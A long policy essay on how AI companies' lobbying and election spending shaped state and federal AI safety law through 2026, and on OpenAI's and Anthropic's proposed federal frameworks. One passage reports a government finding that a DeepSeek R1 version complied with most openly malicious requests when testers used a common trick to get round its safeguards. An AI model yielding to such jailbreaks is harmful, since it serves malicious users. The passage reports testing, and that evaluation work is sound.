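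In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Karam Kang (2016) matched federal energy bills from 2007 and 2008 with energy companies' lobbying spending to estimate more directly how much the money changed each policy's chance of becoming law. The effect was very small, but the average return on lobbying was over 130% because a single energy policy could be worth so much to a company.

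Both studies cover Congress before super PACs existed, and state legislators, who have smaller staffs, may be easier to persuade. Still, the studies suggest that whoever wants a new AI law will usually lose, whether or not anyone spends much to stop it. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Many of the others would probably have failed even without any lobbying.

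This advantage helps AI companies in a state that has no AI law. Once states have passed laws, it works against companies that want Congress to override those laws, because the companies are now the ones asking for change.

### California's two safety bills

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have required developers to have a safety plan and a way to shut the model down. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the bill would also have made developers liable for harms their models caused.

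Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Anthropic had first asked for changes, and Wiener made several of them, including removing the state's power to sue a careless developer before any harm had occurred. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the Assembly approved the bill by 41 votes to 9, but that the Chamber of Commerce and other organisations urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

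The California governor's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objects mainly that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model for something risky.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, although both objections apply to it. The law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its duties don't depend on how customers use them. But it requires much less of developers than the vetoed bill did. The largest must publish and follow a safety plan, and all covered developers must report serious incidents to the state. SB 53 doesn't require a shutdown capability or create new liability for harm caused by a model. Company opposition to the shutdown and liability rules therefore seems a better explanation for the veto than Newsom's stated reasons.

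Newsom also had expert advice supporting a lighter law. After the veto, he asked a group of researchers led by Fei-Fei Li to suggest new rules. Li, a computer scientist, had opposed SB 1047, and her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). The group's 2025 report recommended that developers disclose more about their safety work, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, all of which SB 53 requires to some extent.

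But the report also favoured independent assessment of models, and SB 53 lost its audit requirement shortly before it passed. San Francisco Public Press found that late amendments also cut fines, narrowed protection for whistleblowers and relaxed the reporting rules, after industry lobbyists had complained about earlier drafts. Under one amendment, a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury, by which time the thief may have had the model for months.

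The public can't see who asked for each amendment. Wiener did not respond to a request for records of his contacts with companies, and the legislature refused to release the records. The companies also disagreed with one another. Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying on SB 53 and endorsed the final version.

### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, by Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. It would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which MultiState describes as 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

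New York's governor can wait until the end of the year to sign a bill and can demand changes in return for signing. In December Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the entire RAISE Act with a near copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The sponsors negotiated some of their terms back before she signed the bill on 19 December, and the legislature passed the agreed amendments in 2026.

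The table compares both versions of the RAISE Act with California's law, based on Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*.

| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the most duties | Those that spent over $100 million on training compute | Those with annual revenue over $500 million | Those with annual revenue over $500 million |
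| Ban on releasing unsafe models | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Must a developer report before harm occurs? | Yes, if it has evidence of a greater risk | Only in limited cases | Only in limited cases |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeated violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations |

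The smaller fines probably matter less than the other changes. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, $10 million is less than two hours' revenue. Removing the release ban was more serious, because a developer can now publish the results of a failed safety test and release the model anyway. The revenue threshold also spares a start-up that has trained a powerful model with investors' money but has not sold much yet.

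The sponsors did improve on California's law. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that developers must describe their safety measures in more detail and report an incident once they reasonably believe it has occurred. New York also created an office, funded by the large developers, to oversee the law.

Opponents of the bill had spent heavily. The American Innovators Network, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz supports, spent more than $300,000 fighting AI regulation in New York in 2025. In the month of Hochul's decision, Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by the same firm, released an advertisement attacking Bores and the bill. Ron Conway, an investor who backed the super PAC, had also helped Hochul raise money in San Francisco. The American Prospect describes the bill's new text as language favoured by the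 technology interests that had held fundraisers for her.

Hochul's office said donations have no effect on her decisions. Supporters of the bill had raised money for her too, and an October event that Bores co-hosted brought in nearly $250,000. Her proposal also went further than Tech:NYC, the state's technology lobby, wanted. Lapowsky's sources said the group preferred parts of the original RAISE Act to SB 53.

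Hochul may have had another reason to copy California. The leading developers already had to comply with SB 53, so a matching law would add little to their burden and weaken the complaint that every state had different rules. President Trump was also threatening to act against state AI laws, and she signed the bill eight days after he issued his executive order (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, 2026, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*).

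Even if no lobbyist persuaded Hochul, companies influenced New York's law by weakening California's SB 53, whose text New York then copied.

### State laws in 2026

In 2026 the federal government itself lobbied against state laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, introduced a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. On 12 February the White House told the state's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

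The letter is stronger evidence of influence than most lobbying leaves, because it is public and came shortly before the bill failed. But it is evidence of the White House's influence, and a government that regards AI companies as national champions may oppose a state law on their behalf without being asked.

The Justice Department has also supported Musk's company xAI in its court challenge to a Minnesota law (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The law bans "nudification", the use of AI to create realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI argued that the ban violated free speech. In September a judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. xAI appealed (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*).

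Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before a court could rule on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. The Act required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination, such as hiring software that treats one group of applicants unfairly. The replacement, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2026, relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The lawsuits may have added pressure, but the state might well have rewritten the law without them, because Polis had wanted changes since he signed the original and the legislature had already postponed it.

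Companies lost in Connecticut, where Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5, a broad AI bill. CCIA had opposed the bill at a hearing in March and asked him in May to veto it.

### The campaign for federal preemption

In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a tax and spending bill. OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state rules that spring, and several technology trade groups supported the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

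The moratorium was less unpopular than the vote count implies. Republican leaders had tried to save it by shortening it to five years and adding exceptions, and when that compromise collapsed, even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it. But many Republican governors and state attorneys general did oppose it because they wanted to keep their own laws, especially those protecting children and artists. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes another Republican attempt that November. The year's defence bill was their best opportunity, but it passed without the measure.

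Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. But an executive order cannot override a state law. Only the Constitution, a treaty, an act of Congress or a rule that Congress has authorised can do that.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that Colorado had by then repealed that law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state laws.

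Congress has come closer to a compromise. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have preempted some state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). One safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing new duties on frontier developers involving risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still protect children, apply their general laws and regulate the companies that use AI.

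In November Trahan proposed turning this ceiling into a floor. If a federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, a ceiling would cancel New York's 72-hour deadline, while a floor would let it survive because it is stricter. Courts might still have to decide harder cases, such as a state law with a shorter deadline but a narrower definition of an incident. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not accepted the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him.

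At the start of December 2026, no federal statute generally preempted state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main attempts to preempt them in the previous year as an order, a framework and a proposed agency statement. The Justice Department had folded its AI task force into a new one that coordinates all its criminal and civil AI enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*. At a debate on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, expected Congress to pass a comprehensive law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

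The companies have a reasonable case for one national standard. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, pointed out at the same debate that some states require online services to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. Small firms will find such conflicts hardest to manage. His group's claim that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035 is much weaker. Most of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, an estimate that rests on the group's own assumptions.

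### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

The accord includes outside auditing, which SB 53 lost after companies lobbied against the bill's stricter provisions. Such a promise may improve safety if the auditor is independent and publishes its findings. But a company can abandon a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive, and no state attorney general can fine it for doing so.

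The accord is at most a partial lobbying victory. It carries no penalties, which suits the companies, but they also agreed to accept auditors, which no law had required, and state laws remain in place. The accord would help companies most if legislators later treated it as a reason not to pass binding rules.

### Who spent what on the 2026 elections?

Two networks of super PACs, Leading the Future and Public First, spent most of the money aimed specifically at AI policy. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) writes that Leading the Future and its allies mainly wanted a single national framework that overrides state laws. They also wanted to defeat legislators who pushed for tougher rules. Public First supports stricter regulation and has close links to Anthropic. Whether Anthropic itself would benefit from such rules is a separate question.

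| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main funders | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, investors; Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and his wife, Anna | Dario Amodei and other supporters of AI safety; Anthropic has funded a linked non-profit |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spending on the Bores primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |
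| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The totals and results come from NDTV Profit. A separate tracker counted $79 million in AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The networks' own totals are higher, probably because they include other costs and state races. Anthropic says its donation to the non-profit cannot pay for election campaigns, but it may free other money for them.

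These sums were much smaller than the $445 million Musk spent on the elections, but they were large for a single issue, and the networks concentrated them on a few candidates.

### The Bores primary

When Alex Bores ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026, Leading the Future set out to defeat him because of the RAISE Act. The two networks spent $21.3 million for and against him in the June Democratic primary. That was over 40% of their primary spending, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

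Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected AI regulation. It also doesn't show that the side with more money wins, since Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent attacking him.

Leading the Future may have cared less about who won than about warning other legislators. A state senator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide not to write an AI bill without anyone knowing. But the warning doesn't seem to have worked well. Wiener won a seat in Congress in November, and so did Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's 2024 law, both with help from Public First. In Utah, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican state senator 69.5% to 30.5% on the same day as the New York primary.

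The campaign also hurt Leading the Future. After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million. Conway said in October that he would not give to the group again.

### Why 41 wins out of 48 says little

Leading the Future's success rate of 85% looks impressive, but many of its candidates ran in safe seats. A candidate who was already certain to win gains nothing from a donation except perhaps a larger majority. To measure the effect of the money, one would subtract the wins expected without it:

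extra wins = actual wins − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

Here p is each candidate's chance of winning without the network's help. Suppose 40 of the 48 had a 97.5% chance and the other eight had a 50% chance. With these invented odds, the expected number of wins would be 39 + 4, or 43, which is two more than the actual 41.

The true odds are unknown, but Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Primaries are a fairer test, because a seat that is safe for one party can still have a close primary. Public First spent more than $1.6 million helping Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who narrowly won her primary. Nobody knows whether she would have lost without the money.

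The same problem makes it unfair to compare the two networks' success rates. Public First won 10 of 17 races, or 59%, but a group that supports candidates in difficult races will lose more often.

Leading the Future's largest effort in a competitive general election failed. A group linked to it spent $4.8 million through two campaign arms to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, but Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

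Neither network can take much credit for the national result. Democrats won both houses of Congress in a strong year for the party, and their candidates benefited from anger about data centres. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, report that both networks had largely stopped supporting candidates directly in general elections. One Republican lobbyist told them that the Republican promise to beat China in AI had not persuaded voters where it needed to. In an NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

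### What a donation buys

Money given to a candidate in a safe seat may still get the donor a hearing afterwards. In a 2016 experiment, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet with some of the group's members, all of whom were political donors. The group told only a randomly chosen set of offices that the visitors were donors. Senior officials attended three to four times as often when their office knew this.

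Politicians who benefit from election spending do not always agree with the funders. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, but he backed state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries in Congress, has called for federal guardrails on AI.

Access is more useful for stopping a bill than for passing one. Suppose a bill has an even chance in the House, in the Senate and with the president, which gives it a one in eight chance of becoming law. An opponent who guarantees its defeat at any one stage stops it, while a supporter who guarantees its approval at one stage only raises its chance to one in four.

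Bills are particularly hard to pass in the Senate, because most need 60 of its 100 votes. Democrats will have 56 seats in January 2027, so they would need four Republicans to pass an AI safety law that the minority was determined to block. Trump could then veto it, and overriding the veto would take two thirds of both houses. If a company persuades a few senators to object, those senators can at least demand a weaker bill in return for their votes.

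Preemption faces the same obstacles. Companies could not get it through a Republican-controlled Congress, and the new House seems less likely to pass the version they wanted. A federal floor that leaves stricter state laws in place would give them much less than they asked for.

### Which changes were the companies' work?

The late changes to SB 53 are the best evidence of company influence. Legislators removed or weakened some of the specific duties that lobbyists had complained about, and at least on audits, the governor's experts had recommended something closer to the original bill. New York's amendments are the next-best evidence because they copied much of the amended SB 53, though Hochul's reasons for them are less clear.

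Lobbying's role in the veto of SB 1047 is less certain. Companies wanted the veto, and Newsom's stated reasons for it don't fit what he signed later. But academics such as Li and several Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, so he might have vetoed it even if the companies had said nothing.

Trump's order gave companies much of what they had asked for, but he also opposed regulation in general and wanted to beat China, so lobbying may have affected the order's timing and wording more than its direction. The lack of a federal safety law is weak evidence of company power, because Congress usually fails to pass new laws even when nobody spends millions to stop them.

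Election spending has achieved the least so far. It may have kept some legislators quiet, but it has not produced a preemption law, and Leading the Future lost two donors because of the backlash. Its remaining influence will depend partly on whether the members it supported are willing to block or weaken bills in the new Congress.

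## When AI companies ask for safety rules, who benefits?

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for binding federal safety rules. Critics suspect that large developers ask for such rules because smaller competitors can't afford to follow them. That suspicion is fair for some rules and wrong for others, depending largely on which companies a rule covers and whether it would make the large developers do anything they don't already do.

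### What a rule costs a small company

Much of the cost of a safety rule is the same for every company. Someone has to write the safety plan, run the tests and deal with the auditor, whether the company has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If F is this fixed yearly cost and R is the company's yearly revenue, then:

burden = F / R

A safety rule that costs $2 million to follow would take up 20% of revenue at a company that earns $10 million, 0.4% at one that earns $500 million, and 0.004% at one that earns $50 billion. A large developer could therefore gain from the rule if it keeps out a start-up that would have cut the developer's profits by more than $2 million.

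Lawmakers can avoid much of this by exempting companies below a threshold. The table shows how much of a burden the same $2 million would be for four invented developers.

| Developer | No threshold | Compute over 10²⁵ FLOP | Revenue over $500m | Anthropic's proposed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm with $10m revenue and small models | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Start-up with $10m revenue and one large model | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
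| Laboratory with $10m revenue, large models and $1.5bn of yearly research spending | 20% | 20% | 0 | 20% |
| Established developer with large models and revenue just over $500m | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Anthropic's test covers a developer whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, if it also earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending criterion lets the test cover developers that spend heavily but fall below the revenue threshold in New York's amended RAISE Act. For the laboratory, $2 million is only about 0.1% of its research budget, so the burden is lighter than the 20% figure makes it look.

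A threshold that uses only compute becomes harder on small firms over time. At the price assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about £14 million. If computing became 30% cheaper every year, the same run would cost about £2.4 million after five years, and many more companies could afford it. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, warned of this in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and argued for regulating companies instead of models.

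Even a good threshold leaves a barrier for companies about to cross it. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed OpenAI's plan provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). She describes the plan's audits and evaluations as a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the frontier. OpenAI gives no figure for the threshold, so nobody can yet say which companies it would cover.

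Waiting can also cost more than the fees. A start-up that spends $20 million a month and has nothing to sell until it releases its model would spend $60 million during a three-month evaluation, thirty times the $2 million in fees. Google could keep selling its previous model in the meantime.

### The two federal plans

OpenAI published its blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on 2 June, and Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) eight days later. Both went further than the executive order President Trump had just signed, which only asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Both plans focus on catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and AI that speeds up its own development.

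| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests models? | The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before public release, and certified private assessors from time to time | The developer, and an independent evaluator that reviews its risk reports; a government agency could take over this role |
| Who could block a release? | Nobody | An agency or a court, under several options |
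| What if the tester lacks time? | The developer may release the model without penalty | The agency may treat the evaluation as inadequate and seek a remedy |
| Penalties | "Enforceable consequences", with no amounts | Fines that rise with global revenue and repeated violations |
| State laws | Congress overrides those on the same frontier risks | Congress overrides them only if federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's strongest proposals, and then narrowly |
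| Protection from lawsuits | No blanket protection | None for following the federal rules |

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could warn that a model was dangerous and its developer could still sell it the next day. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response, and it could face lawsuits if the model did serious harm. Fatima Khan thinks this would work for most risks but not for the worst ones, because a lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe.

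She is more critical of the deadline because it would weaken the rule when CAISI was busiest. If three companies submitted models in the same month and CAISI had enough staff to test only two, the third could release its model untested. She suggests giving CAISI a limited extension in such cases. But she accepts that OpenAI's plan has one advantage, that no single government office can censor a company's product.

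Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares frontier models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and says the government should be able to block or reverse the release of an unsafe one. This went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

The framework is more cautious than the essay. Anthropic offers several "possible approaches" to the blocking power and says that lawmakers could start with something lighter. The framework doesn't clearly require an evaluator to finish before each release. One option would let the agency act only by suing. Another would require a specific violation, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe, so the agency couldn't rely on its own judgement of the risk. These limits make abuse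 less likely, but officials who spotted a danger the evaluator had missed might have to let the release go ahead.

### What would the companies have to change?

Many of the proposed duties match what the two companies already do. Both publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic's policy already provides for the risk reports it wants Congress to require. OpenAI says that frontier developers already work with CAISI on tests before release. Anthropic has also published the compliance framework that California's SB 53 requires. Writing such practices into law would add little burden for the two companies, but it could still be worthwhile because a less careful competitor might not adopt them otherwise.

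Legislators also seem to find it easiest to require what companies already do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that modest bills mirroring industry practice became law, while the strictest failed. Companies can therefore influence a law years in advance through the practices they adopt voluntarily.

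The new duties are more revealing. Anthropic would have to show the full version of its risk report to an outside evaluator, who could say publicly that the company had understated a danger. OpenAI would have to publish CAISI's criticisms and submit to a yearly audit. Both companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on 29 September. It also covers an outside auditor, according to the Associated Press, but the companies could be punished for refusing one only if a law required it.

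The blocking power could cost developers the most. If a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue had a new model that would raise its sales by 10%, a three-month delay would cost it about $1.25 billion. Anthropic doesn't specify a percentage for fines, but a fine of 1% of global revenue would be $500 million. Anthropic is unlikely to support such powers as a way to burden start-ups, since its threshold exempts most of them. A more plausible commercial motive is that Anthropic expects its models to pass more often than those of OpenAI or xAI.

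The rule would also be harder on companies that publish their models' weights. Anthropic could restrict access to Claude if an agency ordered it to, but a developer can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. If the agency expected every model to be recallable, it would in effect ban the largest open models, which Anthropic doesn't sell.

OpenAI would pay for evaluations and audits, but several of its other requests would save or earn it money. Overriding state laws would cut its compliance work. OpenAI wants federal agencies to refuse frontier models that haven't gone through a recognised evaluation. Fatima Khan considers this reasonable but warns that it could limit government buyers to a short list of established companies. OpenAI also asks for public investment in computing, energy and infrastructure, which would benefit the companies that use the most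 of all three.

Fatima Khan worries most about the order in which Congress might act. It could override state laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop reliable tests for loss of control or for AI that improves itself. Developers might then face no working rules, state or federal. Congress could prevent this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement was operating.

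Anthropic's position on state laws is stricter, but a federal law that followed the company's framework could still replace New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents with a 15-day one.

### Anthropic's paper on the race with China

Anthropic's *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (May 2026) describes one future in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and another in which the two countries are almost level. Anthropic argues that compute will largely determine which one happens. It cites a forecast that Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, will produce only 4% as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

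Anthropic believes that Chinese developers stay close to American ones by smuggling American chips, renting them in other countries, and "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. It says they do this distillation through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic asks the US government to tighten controls on chips and chip-making machines, punish unauthorised distillation, and promote American AI abroad. When the paper appeared, American export controls did not cover renting chips abroad, but a Bureau of Industry and Security rule of November 2026 now restricts it.

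The paper also argues that a close race would be less safe, because developers would hurry their releases and governments would hesitate to slow them down. Anthropic cites CAISI's finding that one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This is good evidence about that model's safeguards, but weaker evidence that a longer American lead would make American companies careful, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still be racing one another.

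All three requests would help Anthropic commercially. Chinese developers with fewer chips would be weaker competitors, and a ban on distillation would protect a product that cost billions to build. If NVIDIA sold fewer chips to China, American developers might also find them easier to buy. But export controls can hurt a company that asks for them. Lau and colleagues report that in June the US government put controls on Anthropic's own models, which forced the company to withdraw one from public use. Anthropic had asked for limits on chips, not models, but it had helped persuade officials that frontier AI was a matter of national security.

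### Does the paper serve Anthropic's market position?

In The Daily Wire's *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World's Global Superpowers*, Nathan Leamer accuses Anthropic of using a real threat from China to justify rules that would "cement the company's own market dominance". He says the company treats model intelligence as decisive because it sells closed, expensive, highly capable models. Leamer runs Build American AI, an advocacy group linked to the super PAC Leading the Future, so his side also has commercial interests in the outcome.

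Leamer's main accusation doesn't fit the paper well. He describes a plan to build a strict domestic safety regime first and negotiate with China afterwards, but none of the paper's three policy requests concerns domestic safety rules. He also says Anthropic implies that governments should broadly restrict open-source AI. The paper warns that users can strip safeguards from open-weight models, but it doesn't propose broad restrictions. Leamer himself supports closing the loopholes in chip controls and defending American models from distillation.

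Leamer is more persuasive about the market. Most businesses don't need the best model, and he argues that one with 80% of its ability at 20% of the price would win many more customers. If so, Chinese models might spread even if America keeps a long lead in capability. Anthropic partly agrees, acknowledging that intelligence isn't enough and expecting cheap Chinese models to sell well in poorer countries if controls stay loose. But Anthropic sells expensive models, so it has little reason to suggest that Washington promote cheap ones.

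### Why some scholars distrust any special AI law

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, makes a broader case against AI-specific rules in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He draws on the economists George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit, and Mancur Olson, who explained why the public seldom stops them. If a rule brings one company $100 million and costs each of 100 million households $1, the company will hire lobbyists and the households won't notice. Dickinson therefore expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to restrain them. He would rely mainly on general laws against fraud and negligence, which courts can apply to AI as they have to older inventions.

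General law has the advantage that no AI company wrote it. But courts usually act after someone has suffered harm, which is too late for an engineered epidemic.

Safety campaigners can also help companies without meaning to. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI. American Baptists campaigned to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited from the bans. In this account, AI safety advocates are the Baptists, whose sincere arguments make a law respectable, and large developers could be the bootleggers. The theory explains how a bad law might pass, but both groups could also support a good one.

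Ball agrees that regulators tend to defer to companies that understand the technology better than they do. But he doubts that AI companies are the only danger, since technology firms have seldom lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep out competitors. He worries at least as much about doctors, lawyers, teachers and other professionals whose work AI might replace. If one agency controlled frontier AI, these groups could lobby it to make the products less useful, for example by requiring a licensed professional to check every answer.

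His solution is to let private bodies regulate AI developers. The government would authorise several of these bodies to certify that a developer takes enough care. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing their models. Clark and Hadfield (2020) had earlier proposed private regulators on a global scale in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, arguing that public regulation moves much more slowly than AI. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI then and later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei lists regulatory markets as one way to carry out his own plan.

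The obvious weakness is that a developer could choose the least demanding body. Ball includes safeguards against this, and Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in important cases. The legal protection Ball proposes would be very valuable to a large developer, arguably more than anything OpenAI or Anthropic requested. An independent scholar can therefore propose a plan that favours the industry more than the industry's own plans do.

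### When a company's interest and the public's agree

A safety rule can benefit both the companies that ask for it and the public. Two developers might each want to spend a month on extra safety tests but fear losing customers to the other. If a law made both take the extra month, neither would lose customers to the other. Each would have a selfish reason to support the law, and their users would get safer models.

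*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) supports this with a mathematical model in which one company creates a general-purpose AI and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. The regulator can set a minimum safety standard for either or both. Well-chosen standards for both can improve safety and performance beyond what they would achieve without regulation, because each company can rely on the other to do its part. Weak standards for the specialist alone can make the product less safe than no standards at all, presumably because the creator leaves the safety work to the specialist, who has to do it anyway. The result is theoretical, but it counts against Mistral and Aleph Alpha's argument that governments should regulate only the uses of AI. It also suggests that a company that asks for rules on its own models may be sincere.

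Governments would need the companies' help even if the companies made every proposal out of self-interest, because most people who know how to test a frontier model work for a company that makes one. Fatima Khan accepts this but wants public officials to have the final say over the tests, publish their methods and have outsiders check them. Otherwise the companies could write a weak test for an apparently strict law. For example, if a benchmark for self-improving AI flagged only models that could run an entire research project alone, a model that did 90% of the work would pass as harmless.

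Officials could also do more of the testing themselves. Fatima Khan says the United States has only about five frontier developers, so it may not need a new industry of private assessors paid by those developers. A draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), or $20 million per developer. Khan expects hiring to be a bigger problem than computing, because CAISI would have to compete with the companies' salaries. Many of its recruits would come from those companies and might return to them, so she recommends waiting periods and rules on conflicts of interest.

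### How to judge a company's proposal

Readers can start by estimating what a proposal would cost the smallest company it covers, including the cost of waiting. This is impossible if the proposal, like OpenAI's, has no threshold. The company behind it should then be asked to name one before anyone accepts its assurance that start-ups won't be harmed.

It also helps to imagine that a university had made the proposal. Independent evaluation of dangerous models would be just as useful, and a rule that lets a company release a model because the regulator is understaffed would look just as odd. Similarly, Wei and colleagues count influence as capture only if the resulting policy harms the public.

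The most informative clauses in a proposal are those that would hurt the company that wrote it when business is going badly. If the company's best model failed a test a week before a competitor's release, OpenAI's plan would let it release the model anyway and explain why, while the stricter versions of Anthropic's might make it wait. It also matters what the company would no longer have to do, such as obey a state law, and whether that relief would begin before the new duties.

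Some clauses pass these tests even though they plainly benefit the company that proposed them. Anthropic, for example, wants a ban on treating a developer better or worse for reasons unrelated to its models' risks. Anthropic has an obvious reason to want this, since the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk, but the ban would protect OpenAI just as well under a president who disliked OpenAI.

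The strongest evidence comes when a legislature takes up the idea, because companies can support a principle in public and ask for exceptions in private. Lobbying forms don't show those requests, so Congress could ask OpenAI and Anthropic to publish every amendment they seek to a federal safety bill. If Anthropic's lobbyists then tried to remove the blocking power, or OpenAI's tried to lengthen CAISI's deadline, voters would learn more from those requests than from either company's plan.
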